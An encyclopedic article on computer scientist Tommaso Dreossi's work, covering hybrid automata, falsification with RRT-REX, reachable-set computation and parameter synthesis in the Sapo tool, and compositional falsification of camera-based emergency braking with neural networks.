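# Tommaso Dreossi: from reachability analysis to the testing of AI-based systems

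## Training in Udine and Grenoble, and the problems he studied

Tommaso Dreossi is a computer scientist who works on methods for checking that a system behaves as its designers intend. He began with mathematical models of neurons, epidemics and car engines, and later turned to systems that contain neural networks.

Dreossi took a master's degree in computer science at the University of Udine, in north-eastern Italy, in 2012, and a doctorate from Udine and Joseph Fourier University in Grenoble in 2016, according to the University of Udine's *Tommaso Dreossi*, a page kept by its bioinformatics group. His Grenoble supervisor's page, Verimag's *Dang Thao*, dates the thesis defence to January 2017. The earlier date fits better with Dreossi's *Sapo* (2016), a description of the software from his thesis, which already gives his address as the University of California, Berkeley, in July 2016. At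 Berkeley he joined Sanjit Seshia's group. He then worked on Amazon's search engine, as he writes in an undated staff profile, insitro's *Tommaso Dreossi*. An online bibliography, *Tommaso Dreossi*, lists papers of his on product search and e-commerce ranking under 2020, which roughly dates his time at Amazon. By 2022 he had moved to insitro, a drug-discovery company in California, which *Parameter synthesis of polynomial dynamical systems* (Casagrande, Dang and colleagues, 2022) gives as his affiliation.

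### Proving and searching

A dynamical system is a rule that gives the next state of something from its present state. In discrete steps, the rule has the form $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, p)$, where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$ and $p$ stands for parameters, constants that fit the general rule to a particular case. Dreossi's doctoral thesis, *Reachability Computation and Parameter Synthesis for Polynomial Dynamical Systems*, starts from a model of hares and lynxes. With 35 hares and 5 lynxes, one small step of the rule gives 35.133 hares and 4.989 lynxes, and two thousand steps trace how the two populations rise and fall. Engineers use the same kind of model for cyber-physical systems, such as cars with automatic braking, in which software controls a physical process.

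The reachable set at a given step contains every state the system can be in at that step, from any allowed starting state and parameter value. Knowing these sets would settle questions of safety. For example, if none of them contains a collision, a collision cannot happen. Running simulations is not enough to find them. Dreossi's example in the thesis is the rule $x_{k+1} = (1 - x_k)x_k$. Starting from 0.05, the values slowly approach zero, but starting from −0.05, they diverge to minus infinity. A tester who tried a thousand starting values between 0 and 1 would see every run approach zero and would not discover that runs starting just below zero diverge.

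One approach is to compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the true reachable set but may be larger. If this set contains no bad state, that proves that none of the system's infinitely many behaviours reaches one. If it does contain a bad state, the system may still be safe, because that state may lie outside the true reachable set. Falsification instead searches for an input that makes the system violate its specification. One such input, called a counterexample, is enough to show that the system is faulty, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system is correct. Dreossi worked on both methods during his doctorate.

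Either way, a program must be able to evaluate the specification. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic proposed in 2004, is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its formulas combine inequalities with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can apply to a stretch of time. A behaviour either satisfies or violates a formula, and its robustness measures by how much. If the distance to the car ahead must always be at least 5 metres, readings of 12, 8 and 6 metres have margins of 7, 3 and 1. The robustness for "always" is the smallest margin, which here is 1. A fourth reading of 4.5 metres would lower it to −0.5, a violation. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin. A search needs robustness to rank safe runs by how close each came to failing, because a yes-or-no result would be the same for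 all of them.

### Hybrid automata and finite precision

Dreossi wrote his first papers at Udine with Carla Piazza and with Alberto Casagrande of the University of Trieste. They studied hybrid automata, which model systems that usually change smoothly but occasionally change abruptly. A hybrid automaton has numerical variables and a finite graph. Each node of the graph, called a location, has a law of motion and a condition, called the invariant, that must hold while the system stays there. Each edge has an activation region, where a jump is possible, and a reset, which changes the variables at the jump.

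*Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza, 2012) uses a bouncing ball as its example. The automaton's variables are height and velocity, and its one location is free flight. Its one edge is active at height zero, where it reverses the velocity and multiplies it by 0.86. A ball dropped from 10 metres rises to about 7.4 metres, then to 5.5, and so on. Infinitely many bounces fit into about 19 seconds, so an algorithm that follows them one at a time never finishes.

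No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid automaton, whether it reaches a given state. This is because the variables have infinite precision. A variable between 0 and 1 can store any whole number $n$ as $2^{-n}$, so it works as an unlimited memory, and an automaton with such memories can imitate any computer program. An algorithm that decided reachability could therefore also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

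Real quantities do not have that precision. Casagrande, Piazza and Alberto Policriti had pointed out in 2009 that the continuous variables of biological models often stand for large counts of discrete things. They proposed an ε-semantics, under which the set of points that satisfies a formula is either empty or contains a ball of radius ε. An algorithm can then compute the states reachable with one jump, then with two, then with three. Each round that adds new states must add a ball of radius ε outside what earlier rounds covered, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many of those. The computation therefore stops, so reachability becomes decidable for automata with bounded invariants.

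In the 2012 paper, Casagrande and colleagues tried this on a model of two coupled neurons, one excitatory and one inhibitory, whose outputs settle into a rhythm. The equations contain the S-shaped function tanh, which makes them hard to analyse. They first replaced tanh with an on-off step, a standard shortcut in models of gene networks, but the rhythm disappeared, leaving a model with four resting points and no cycle. A function of three straight pieces kept the rhythm and produced an automaton with nine locations.

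Even so, exact analysis of that automaton is misleading about the origin. A system that starts at exactly (0, 0) stays there for ever, and every other start leads to the cycle. A noisy neuron would not stay at the origin. Casagrande and colleagues proved that any automaton of this piecewise kind with at least two different long-run behaviours, and a single possible evolution from each point, is "fragile", meaning that some state that is unreachable in the exact model becomes reachable under any noise, however small. They then used a version of ε-semantics that thickens each basic condition by ε, and concluded that under it every trajectory that starts at least 2ε from the cycle converges to a tube of diameter 2ε around the cycle.

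The algebra program REDLOG confirmed the key formula in a few seconds, after the three had fixed the parameters, replaced the motion with first-degree polynomials and simplified the formulas by hand. They chose to test a convergence property because computing the reachable set directly would have been too demanding. The formula they wrote out covers one of the nine locations, and they note that the others need only a change in the boundary lines.

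A result of this sort holds for an approximate version of the model, and what it guarantees about the original depends on the kind of approximation. In *Approximated Symbolic Computations over Hybrid Automata*, Casagrande, Dreossi and Piazza (2013) combined two kinds in one framework. The first, following Martin Fränzle, adds noise to the motion and over-approximates the reachable states, so it can show that a state is unreachable. The second uses ε-semantics to under-approximate them, so a bad state found this way is a real fault. They tested the implementation on a model of a railroad crossing. In *pyHybrid Analysis*, Casagrande and Dreossi (2013) presented the Python package *pyHybridAnalysis*, which implements ε-semantics and lets users analyse their own hybrid automata.

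### The joint doctorate and Toyota

During his doctorate, Dreossi moved from hybrid automata to polynomial dynamical systems, for which he built the Sapo tool. Piazza supervised the thesis at Udine, and Thao Dang, of the French research centre CNRS, supervised it at Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble. Sriram Sankaranarayanan and Radu Grosu reviewed it. In the acknowledgements, Dreossi thanks Oded Maler, the co-inventor of STL, for discussions and a "constant flow of reading suggestions". He describes an internship at Toyota as a great learning experience and credits Jim Kapinski, Jyotirmoy Deshmukh and Xiaoqing Jin with introducing him to industrial problems. The thesis gives no date for the internship. According to Verimag, Toyota had been funding Dang's work on the design of embedded systems since 2013.

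Dreossi's first paper on falsification, *Falsifying Oscillation Properties of Parametric Biological Models* (Dang and Dreossi, 2013), examined whether drifting parameters could disrupt the chemical oscillations of the slime mould *Dictyostelium*. Dang and Dreossi wrote the oscillation requirement as a hybrid automaton. It waits for the start-up phase to pass, stores the current state, and measures the period as the time the system takes to return to that state. It then checks once per period whether the system is back within ε of the stored state. The search favours simulations that are moving towards a missed return.

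### RRT-REX

The Toyota connection led in 2015 to a more general tool, RRT-REX, named after the rapidly exploring random trees that robot planners use to find paths. Dreossi and Dang, at Verimag, described it in *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*, written with Alexandre Donzé at Berkeley and Kapinski, Jin and Deshmukh at Toyota. Donzé, Jin and Deshmukh had already published with Seshia in 2013.

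RRT-REX takes an STL formula and a model in Simulink, the standard modelling software for engine control. It needs only a simulator that it can restart from any state, not the model's equations. Restarting from any state is easy with a model but, as the authors concede, often impossible with a physical system on a test bench.

The tree grows from the initial state. In each round, the program picks a region of the state space, giving more weight to poorly explored regions. It draws a random goal state inside the chosen region, then selects, from the existing states nearest to that goal, the one whose history has the lowest robustness. It simulates a short step from the selected state with a chosen input and adds the new state to the tree. The search ends when a branch has negative robustness or the rounds run out.

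The search is guided by both robustness and coverage because robustness alone can trap it in a spot where every small change looks safer, while coverage alone does not account for the requirement. Coverage is one minus the star discrepancy, which is the largest gap between a box's share of the visited states and its share of the volume, over all boxes that share a corner with the whole space. For example, a box that fills a quarter of the space and holds 70 of 100 states has a gap of 0.45. Computing the star discrepancy exactly is too slow, so the program uses upper and lower bounds.

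Most branches are shorter than the period the formula covers, so their true robustness is unknown. If a signal must stay above 1 from second 10 to second 20 and the simulation has reached second 15, the smallest margin since second 10 is an upper limit on the final robustness. Once that limit is negative, the requirement has failed, whatever comes later. To guide the search in less clear cases, the program holds the signal at its last value for the remaining time, but it never reports a violation based on those assumed values.

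Dreossi and colleagues compared RRT-REX with S-TaLiRo, a leading falsification tool co-written by Sankaranarayanan, who later reviewed Dreossi's thesis. S-TaLiRo fixes a whole input signal before each simulation and uses the robustness of the finished run to choose the next signal. The times below are averages over ten trials.

| Model | Requirement | RRT-REX | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity integrator | output below 20 for 50 s | violated, 61 s | violated, 105 s |
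| | output below 50 for 200 s | violated, 432 s | none found, 1,103 s |
| | output below 150 for 500 s | violated, 2,251 s | none found, 9,771 s |
| Fuel control | air-fuel signal within 0.05 | violated, 1,162 s | none found, 5,737 s |
| | air-fuel signal within 0.02 | violated, 1,658 s | none found, 6,755 s |
| | average error at most 0.05 at second 50 | none found, 6,359 s | violated, 929 s |
| Diesel air path | signal below 2 | violated, 14 s | violated, 35 s |
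| | signal below 4 | violated, 156 s | violated, 46 s |
| | signal below 6 | violated in some trials, 416 s | violated, 204 s |
| Mode selection | three lower limits on outputs | none found, 372–402 s | none found, 813–998 s |

The integrator is an academic example that suits the tree. Its output rises by one each second that the sampled input is positive and falls by one each second that it is negative. To reach 30 within 50 seconds, 40 of the 50 inputs must be positive, which happens about once in 100,000 attempts with random inputs. RRT-REX can extend a branch on which the output is already high, so it doesn't need to generate the whole sequence at once.

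On the fuel controller of a petrol engine, each tool found violations that the other missed. RRT-REX failed on the requirement that applies only at second 50, because a partial simulation gives no indication of whether it is heading for a violation at that instant. The authors identify this as the method's weak point. On the diesel model, which came from industry and has more than 3,000 blocks, RRT-REX did better on the easiest limit because it could stop after a few short simulations. On the two harder limits, S-TaLiRo used robustness to reach a violation almost directly, while the randomness in RRT-REX's tree only slowed the search. The authors had set the limits well below the signal's real worst case to reduce computing time, so these violations are not evidence of a faulty diesel controller.

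With their default settings, both tools failed to find a violation in the mode-selection model, a simplified version of a proprietary model. The violation was known from the model's structure to occur only when eight inputs, each ranging from 0 to 100, all fall within a specific tenth of their range at the same moment. The chance of this in one random draw is one in a hundred million.

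## Computing reachable sets and safe parameters with Sapo

Sapo, the C++ program from Dreossi's thesis, addresses two problems about polynomial dynamical systems, in which the next state is a polynomial function of the current one. For bounded-time reachability, the user supplies a set of starting states $X_0$, a set of parameter values $P$ and a number of steps $T$. The program returns a flowpipe, a sequence of sets $X_0, X_1, \dots, X_T$ that contains every run. For parameter synthesis, the user also supplies a requirement in STL, and the aim is to find the largest part of $P$ for which every run from $X_0$ meets the requirement.

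A few simulations cannot solve either problem, as the diverging runs of the rule $x_{k+1} = (1 - x_k)x_k$ showed. Sapo instead moves the whole set of states forward at once.

Dreossi's thesis shows that both problems can in principle be solved exactly if the system is polynomial and the number of steps is fixed, because they reduce to formulas about real numbers that an algorithm can decide. In one example, $x_{k+1} = p x_k^2$, the initial state is between 0.1 and 0.2 and $p$ is between −1 and 1. If the next state must be at most 0.03, the algorithm finds that $p$ must be at most 3/4. However, the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the degree of the formula, and in this example the degree doubles in a single step. Sapo therefore computes over-approximations.

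### Bounding a polynomial

Enclosing the next set requires a bound on how large a polynomial can become on the current one. Finding the exact maximum is usually slow, so Sapo uses an upper bound that is faster to compute, taken from the polynomial's Bernstein coefficients. Thao Dang and Romain Testylier used these coefficients in 2012 to compute reachable sets with boxes. Dreossi extended their method to systems with parameters and to more flexible shapes.

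For a polynomial $\pi(x) = a_0 + a_1x + \dots + a_dx^d$, the Bernstein coefficients are

$$b_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \frac{\binom{i}{j}}{\binom{d}{j}}\, a_j, \qquad i = 0, \dots, d.$$

With several variables, $i$, $j$ and $d$ become lists with one entry per variable, and each binomial becomes a product. The denominator $\binom{d}{i}$ in Dreossi's 2016 description of the tool is a misprint.

For $x$ between 0 and 1, $\pi(x)$ is a weighted average of the $b_i$. The weights are $\binom{d}{i}x^i(1-x)^{d-i}$, which are never negative and add up to one. The polynomial therefore stays between its smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients. The first and last coefficients equal $\pi(0)$ and $\pi(1)$, so if the largest coefficient is one of these, the upper bound is exact.

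The rule $(1-x)x = x - x^2$ has $a_0 = 0$, $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = -1$. Its Bernstein coefficients are

$$b_0 = 0, \qquad b_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad b_2 = \tfrac{2}{2}\cdot 1 + 1\cdot(-1) = 0.$$

From the starting set [0, 1], the method therefore gives [0, 0.5] as the next set. The true one is [0, 0.25], because the polynomial peaks at 0.25 when $x$ is one half. (The misprinted formula would give $b_2 = 1$, although the polynomial is 0 at $x = 1$.)

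The bounds hold only between 0 and 1, so the next step needs a map $v$ that stretches the unit interval onto the current set. For [0, 0.5] this is $v(x) = 0.5x$. Substituting it into the rule gives $0.5x - 0.25x^2$, with coefficients 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so the second set is [0, 0.25]. The true second set is [0, 0.1875]. The gap comes from the first step. The second step adds no error, since the rule sends [0, 0.5] exactly to [0, 0.25]. From the second step on, each set in the flowpipe equals the true set from one step earlier.

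Splitting the starting set removes the error. On each half of [0, 1] the largest coefficient is 0.25, which is the true maximum. Dreossi's thesis includes a procedure for choosing where to split, which requires more computation.

The same calculation detects the runs that diverge. From [−0.05, 0.05], the map is $v(x) = 0.1x - 0.05$ and the coefficients are −0.0525, 0.0025 and 0.0475. The next set is therefore [−0.0525, 0.0475]. Its lower end has moved away from zero and continues to do so at every later step.

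A box in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ faces, and Sapo bounds the position of each one separately. For a face pointing in direction $D_i$, it needs an upper bound on $D_i f(x, p)$ over all current states $x$ and all parameter values $p$. It substitutes $v(x)$ for $x$ and computes the Bernstein coefficients, which are expressions in $p$. The largest value any of them takes over $P$ fixes the position of the face. Sapo requires $f$ to be linear in the parameters so that linear programming, a fast standard method, can find that value.

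The number of coefficients grows exponentially with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 3 in each of 10 variables has $4^{10}$ coefficients, about a million. Dreossi rearranged an existing matrix method to compute them faster. With 7 variables of degree 3, the direct formula took 166 seconds, the existing matrix method took 1.36 seconds, and his version took 0.74 seconds. With 10 variables, only his version finished within the three-minute limit, in 77 seconds.

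Sapo also computes the coefficients only once per run, rather than at every step. The directions of the faces don't change, so the program can use symbols for the position and size of the current set and fill in the numbers at each step. For a box in 17 dimensions over 300 steps, it computes 34 sets of coefficients instead of 10,200.

### Boxes, parallelotopes and bundles

A box is often a poor fit, because it ignores relations between variables. Dreossi's main example is the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population into susceptible ($s$), infected ($i$) and removed ($r$) fractions:

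$$s_{k+1} = s_k - \beta s_k i_k, \qquad i_{k+1} = i_k + \beta s_k i_k - \gamma i_k, \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k + \gamma i_k.$$

$\beta$ controls how fast the disease spreads and $\gamma$ how fast people leave the infected group. In one worked step, $s$ starts between 0.80 and 0.85, $i$ between 0.15 and 0.20, and $r$ at zero, with $\beta$ from 0.35 to 0.36 and $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.06. The next box has $s$ between 0.7424 and 0.8054 and $i$ between 0.1830 and 0.2512. The starting box includes the impossible state $s = 0.85$, $i = 0.20$, which adds up to 105% of the population.

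A parallelotope, which generalizes a parallelogram to any number of dimensions, can exclude such states. Its faces come in parallel pairs that need not line up with the axes, so one pair can limit the sum $s + i$ directly. In the thesis, Dreossi starts from a parallelotope with $s + i$ between 0.95 and 1, and after one step the upper limit is 0.9925. The Bernstein method still works, with only the map $v$ changed, because a parallelotope, like a box, is a stretched and tilted copy of the unit box.

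Most polytopes (convex shapes with flat sides), such as triangles, are not tilted or stretched copies of the unit box. *Parallelotope Bundles for Polynomial Reachability* (Dreossi, Dang and Piazza, 2016) represents a polytope as a bundle, a collection of parallelotopes whose overlap is the polytope. Two parallelograms are enough for a triangle. To move the polytope forward, Sapo encloses the image of each parallelotope and takes the overlap of these enclosures. The true next set lies inside every enclosure, so it also lies inside their overlap.

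There are two ways to bound the image of a bundle. The first takes less computation and bounds the image of each parallelotope only in that parallelotope's own directions. The second is more accurate and uses every direction in the bundle for every parallelotope. With $b$ parallelotopes, $n$ variables and $k$ directions, Dreossi and colleagues count $2nb + k$ optimisations for the first and $2kb + k$ for the second. For a bundle they used on the SIR model, with four parallelotopes and six directions, the first takes 30 optimisations and the second takes 54.

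Smaller parallelotopes also give tighter bounds, so Sapo trims each one until its faces touch the polytope, and can regroup the directions into new parallelotopes. Finding the best grouping takes too much computation, so the program tries random changes and keeps the one with the best score, which combines approximate volume with the angles between faces. On a two-variable test system, trying 500 random groupings per step made the flowpipe visibly tighter, but raised the time for 25 steps from about 0.2 seconds to between 1 and 2 seconds.

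### Finding safe parameters

Parameter synthesis uses the same coefficients to find safe parameter values. In the example $x_{k+1} = p x_k^2$, the map onto the starting set is $v(x) = 0.1 + 0.1x$, and the Bernstein coefficients of the next state are $0.01p$, $0.02p$ and $0.04p$. If all three are at most 0.03, so is the next state. The third coefficient sets the strictest limit, $p \le 0.75$, which is the same answer as the exact algorithm gives.

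In general, each inequality in the requirement produces linear constraints on the parameters, which Sapo adds to those already defining $P$. It then solves a single linear program to check whether any parameter values satisfy all the constraints.

In the SIR model, the shape of the state set greatly affects which parameters are found safe. Dreossi requires the infected fraction to be at most 0.248 one step after the starting box above. The deciding constraint, $0.17\beta - 0.20\gamma \le 0.048$, leaves a small triangle, about 4% of the original parameter set. It comes from the state $s = 0.85$, $i = 0.20$, which is impossible because the two fractions add up to more than the whole population. Without such states, the worst-case infected fraction would be 0.2476, and every parameter value in the original set would pass. A bundle could exclude these states, but Sapo's synthesis accepts only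 a single box or parallelotope.

Sapo handles longer requirements by structural induction, working through the formula part by part. For "A and B", it keeps the parameter values that both parts allow. For "A or B", it keeps those that either part allows. The result may not be convex, so Sapo stores it as a list of polytopes. For "always A", it removes the values that could violate A at the next step, moves the states forward using only the remaining values, and repeats. Removing these values early keeps the later state sets smaller.

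"A until B" takes more work because B may become true at any step in the time window. At each step, Sapo records the parameter values that guarantee B at that step. It then continues with the values that guarantee A, in case B can be reached later. One of Dreossi's examples is an Ebola model with a quarantine group. The requirement is that at most 4.5% of the population is in quarantine until the infected share is at most 23%, which must happen between steps 10 and 15. Sapo found six polytopes of suitable quarantine and release rates in 0.15 seconds.

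Every parameter value that Sapo returns is safe for the model, but Sapo may also reject safe values. One reason is that the state sets it computes are too large. Another is that Sapo accepts a parameter value for the condition "A or B" only if all states satisfy A or all states satisfy B, so it rejects a value for which some states satisfy only A and the rest only B. An empty result therefore does not prove that no safe value exists.

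### What the experiments showed

The table gives the times for computing flowpipes. Dreossi's thesis and the bundle paper give two sets of times for some runs, one in the text and one in the captions. The 2016 tool description repeats the caption times for the SIR model and the quadcopter.

| Model | Variables | Steps | Shape | Time in text | Time in caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR epidemic | 3 | 60 | box | 0.05 s | 0.12 s |
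| | | | 4 parallelotopes | 1.04 s | 2.83 s |
| Honeybees choosing a nest | 5 | 1,500 | box | 6.57 s | 6.57 s |
| | | | 2 parallelotopes | 26.90 s | 26.90 s |
| | | | 3 parallelotopes | 81.27 s | 81.27 s |
| Quadcopter | 17 | 300 | box | 9.40 s | 17.74 s |
| | | | 2 parallelotopes | 20.32 s | 39.07 s |

The number of steps for the SIR model is also inconsistent. Dreossi gives 300 in the text of the tool description, but its appendix, the thesis and the bundle paper all give 60, so 60 is more likely. On either set of times, the bundle took more than 20 times as long as the box. The bundle's flowpipe is clearly tighter in the plots, where it lies inside the box's throughout. The papers don't report how much smaller it is, or how close it comes to the true reachable set.

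The quadcopter is the best evidence that the method can handle larger systems. Thirteen of its variables describe the drone and four describe the controller, which has to raise the drone from a height of about 0.2 to 1. The model represents rotation with quaternions, which use four numbers, because angles would have introduced sines and cosines, which are not polynomials. The 300 steps cover three seconds of flight. Adding one parallelotope to the box roughly doubled the running time but greatly reduced the wrapping effect, in which the excess from each enclosure carries over into the next and grows. Dreossi and colleagues ran this on a laptop with 4 GB of memory. They computed where the drone could go but did not check the result against a safety requirement.

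One synthesis problem in the tool description is to find the values of $\beta$ between 0.18 and 0.20 and $\gamma$ between 0.05 and 0.06 that keep the infected fraction at or below 0.44 from step 50 to step 100. Sapo returned a polytope of valid values in 0.83 seconds. For an influenza model with four variables, the problem was to find rates of antiviral treatment and degrees of social distancing that keep the infected fraction at or below 0.4235 for 50 steps. After 6.27 seconds, Sapo returned a tiny corner of the allowed range where both measures were near their maximum.

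Sapo's running time also depends on the formula. In tests on the Ebola model with two unknown parameters, Dreossi extended the window of an "until" requirement to cover steps 100 to 200. Sapo returned 101 polytopes for each of two formulas, taking 2 seconds for one and 24 for the other. A third formula had no valid parameter values in that window and took 1.4 seconds. In the worst case, the number of operations grows exponentially with the nesting of "until" operators, although he considers such cases not typical of real problems.

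### Limits and later development

Sapo's guarantees apply to the model it analyses, over a fixed number of discrete steps. Dreossi used Euler's method, which assumes a constant rate of change during each short step, to convert some of the test models from continuous to discrete time. A proof about a converted model does not establish how the original behaves between steps or how large the conversion error is. The 2016 version also cannot analyse hybrid automata, the subject of Dreossi's first papers, though he planned to add support for those with polynomial dynamics.

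The tool he considered closest to Sapo was Flow\*, by Xin Chen, Erika Ábrahám and Sriram Sankaranarayanan. It encloses runs in Taylor models, which combine a polynomial approximation with an interval that covers the error, and it can analyse hybrid automata. In a later comparison, Casagrande and colleagues note that Flow\* does not handle systems with parameters, which are Sapo's speciality. Neither of the 2016 papers compares the two tools on the same problem. Dreossi left that for later, so his timings do not show which is faster or more accurate.

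Others took up the method after Dreossi had moved on to other work. Casagrande and colleagues list Kaa, a reimplementation of Sapo, among the related tools in their 2022 journal paper. Sapo moved from Dreossi's personal GitHub account to a shared one, and its repository now offers a C++ library, an optional command-line program and a link to a web interface. The repository has 689 commits, or recorded changes, but no formal releases. Its front page does not show how many of those commits date from 2025 or 2026.

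The 2022 paper, which Dreossi co-wrote while at insitro, describes the web application and a new input language, SIL, for specifying models and requirements. Casagrande and colleagues also refined the algorithms to give more precise results. They applied Sapo to an epidemic model and used it to make neural network verification more accurate.

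## Berkeley: finding failures caused by neural networks

Dreossi had joined Seshia's group at Berkeley by July 2016. He had probably arrived only a few months earlier, since the paper on parallelotope bundles that he and his colleagues published that April still listed him at Udine and Verimag. At Berkeley he began working on systems that contain neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

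### The Verified AI agenda

The group set out its research agenda the same summer in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), which defined "Verified AI" as the goal of designing AI-based systems that provably meet mathematically stated requirements. Verification normally needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a precise requirement, and machine learning makes all three hard to supply. The paper describes five challenges and makes a proposal for each.

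| Challenge | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Modelling an environment as varied as city traffic | Work out which assumptions keep the system safe, and monitor them while it runs |
| Specifying what a learned component should do | Specify the behaviour of the whole system instead |
| Modelling a component that learns | Use simplified versions of it, and explanations of its outputs |
| Generating training and test data | Generate data at random, subject to formal constraints |
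| Scaling up to large systems | Build new engines for numerical requirements and for checks at run time |

Dreossi did not co-write the agenda, but his Berkeley papers pursue several of these proposals, and a revised version of the agenda cites three of those papers. A later version ran in the July 2022 issue of *Communications of the ACM* (CACM, *Toward Verified AI*).

Image recognition shows why specification is so difficult. It is easy to write the requirement that a sorting program's output must contain the same items as its input, in order. Nobody has a comparable formula for which grids of pixels show a pedestrian, and writing one would amount to solving the recognition problem. Seshia and colleagues therefore proposed leaving the recognition component without an exact specification. A requirement for the whole car, such as always keeping a minimum distance from other objects, is easy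 to state because it doesn't mention pictures.

### Compositional falsification

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applied this idea to automatic emergency braking. A neural network checks camera pictures for obstacles ahead, and a controller decides whether to brake. Searching all possible pictures for one that causes a crash is infeasible, because the number of possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels has more than four million digits.

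The method narrows the search to situations in which the network's answer matters:

1. Replace the network with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and find the set $U^+$ of starting conditions from which the car meets the requirement.
2. Replace it with a classifier that is always wrong, and find the corresponding set $U^-$.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result, $U_{rou} = U^+ \setminus U^-$, is the region of uncertainty, where safety depends on the network.
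4. Search this region for scenes that the real network misclassifies.
5. Simulate the complete system, with the real network, on those scenes. If none of them leads to a violation, update the region and search again until a failure turns up or time runs out.

Starting conditions outside $U^+$ lead to a violation even with perfect perception. The method also reports these violations, although the network does not cause them. For the simulations, the three used Breach, an STL falsification tool that Donzé had written.

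As an illustration, a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, can brake at 8 m/s², and must stay at least 5 metres away from the obstacle for the next 4 seconds. With perfect perception it brakes at once and stops after $20^2/(2 \cdot 8) = 25$ metres, so it is safe if it starts at least 30 metres away. With perception that is always wrong it never brakes and covers 80 metres, so it is safe only if it starts at least 85 metres away. Only starting distances between 30 and 85 metres need study, because only there does the car's safety depend on the classifier.

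A mistake in that range may still be harmless. When the car is 50 metres from the obstacle, it can travel for another second before it has to brake, so a network that misses the obstacle for half a second causes no violation. This is why the last step simulates the complete system.

### Searching scenes instead of pixels

Dreossi and colleagues searched the region by varying a few meaningful properties of a scene rather than individual pixels. These properties form an abstract feature space. In their main example, the space is a cube whose three dimensions, each running from 0 to 1, are the sideways position of a car on a desert highway, its distance from the camera, and the brightness of the picture. A program turns each point of the cube into a picture. The point (0, 0, 0) gives a dark picture with the car close by on the left, and (1, 1, 1) gives a bright one with the car far away on the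 right.

Points drawn at random tend to cluster and leave gaps. The three used low-discrepancy sequences instead, which fill the space more evenly and can stop at any point. (Discrepancy is also the basis of the coverage measure in RRT-REX.)

The Halton sequence is built by writing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in a prime base, reversing their digits and putting them after the radix point. In base 2, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are written as 1, 10 and 11, which become 0.1, 0.01 and 0.11, or 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. Each dimension uses a different prime. With base 3 for the second dimension, the first three points are (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3) and (3/4, 1/9).

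In a lattice sequence of $m$ points, the first coordinate increases in steps of $1/m$. Every other coordinate of the $i$-th point is the fractional part of $i\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an irrational number. With $\alpha = \sqrt{2}$, these values begin 0.414, 0.828, 0.243.

The three tested two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on 1,000 lattice points. From the results they interpolated a simple function for each network that predicts its answer anywhere in the cube. On 300 new random scenes, the function for AlexNet disagreed with the network on 26 (a rate of 0.0867), and the function for Inception-v3 disagreed on 52 (0.1733). These rates measure how well the functions approximate the networks, not how often the networks missed the car. Inception-v3 recognised the car in more pictures than AlexNet did, although its approximation was worse.

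AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road, possibly because it had seen too few such examples in training. Inception-v3 made one isolated mistake among correct answers, which a coarse search would easily miss. The networks date from 2012 and 2015 and were trained on ImageNet, a general collection of labelled pictures, so their mistakes are not evidence about the perception systems of current self-driving cars.

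### Two braking systems

The first case study is a Simulink model of a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on the camera and the network. The distance between the vehicles must always stay above zero.

After computing the region of uncertainty, Dreossi and colleagues picked starting conditions inside it and combined them with pictures that AlexNet was likely to misclassify. They matched distances to pictures by hand, so that 40 metres, for example, corresponds to 0.2 in the cube. In all the tests below, the brightness is 0.2.

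| Starting speed | Starting distance | Sideways position of the other car | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | 0.5 (middle) | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | 0.5 (middle) | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | 1.0 (right) | 9.09 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.5 (middle) | −24.38 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | 0.0 (left) | 12.41 |

Negative robustness here means a collision. The paired rows are the strongest evidence in the study. Each pair has the same speed and distance, but moving the other car out of the middle of the road, where AlexNet tended to miss it, prevented the crash. Three other candidates from the region were safe, with robustness between 7.40 and 9.93.

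Inception-v3's isolated mistake did not affect safety. The other car was 4.88 metres away at the time, well within radar range, so the braking system did not need the camera.

The second case study, which the three added in the extended version of the paper, uses a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. The car has to brake for cows. They trained a small eight-layer network on 800 road images and validated it on another 200, where it was 95% accurate. They then varied the cow's rotation, its sideways position by up to 4 metres either way, and the amount of red in the picture. Using Halton sampling, they found a cluster of mistakes and an isolated one.

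Most of the misclassified images they tried in the simulator led to a collision, but they don't report how many they tried. The study shows that errors in a network with 95% accuracy can cause crashes, but it doesn't test the region of uncertainty, because they skipped the perfect and always-wrong classifiers.

### What a failed search means

The main objection to this approach, as to all falsification, is that failing to find a failure does not prove the system correct. Dreossi and colleagues agree, and write that for systems of this kind "one cannot expect to prove system correctness". A failure may lie between the sampled points, or depend on something outside the chosen dimensions, such as rain. Breach also estimates the safe sets by sampling, so the edges of the region of uncertainty are approximate. A situation that is safe with both imaginary classifiers may still be unsafe with a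 real one, because a network that detects an obstacle in some frames and misses it in others could, in principle, make a controller behave worse than it would with either imaginary classifier.

This gives much weaker assurance than Sapo does, but Sapo needs polynomial equations, and a braking system with a camera has no such description. The three outline a route to proof, which they left for future work. It would need a verifier that can prove the two simplified systems safe and a way to cover the whole region of uncertainty rather than sample it.

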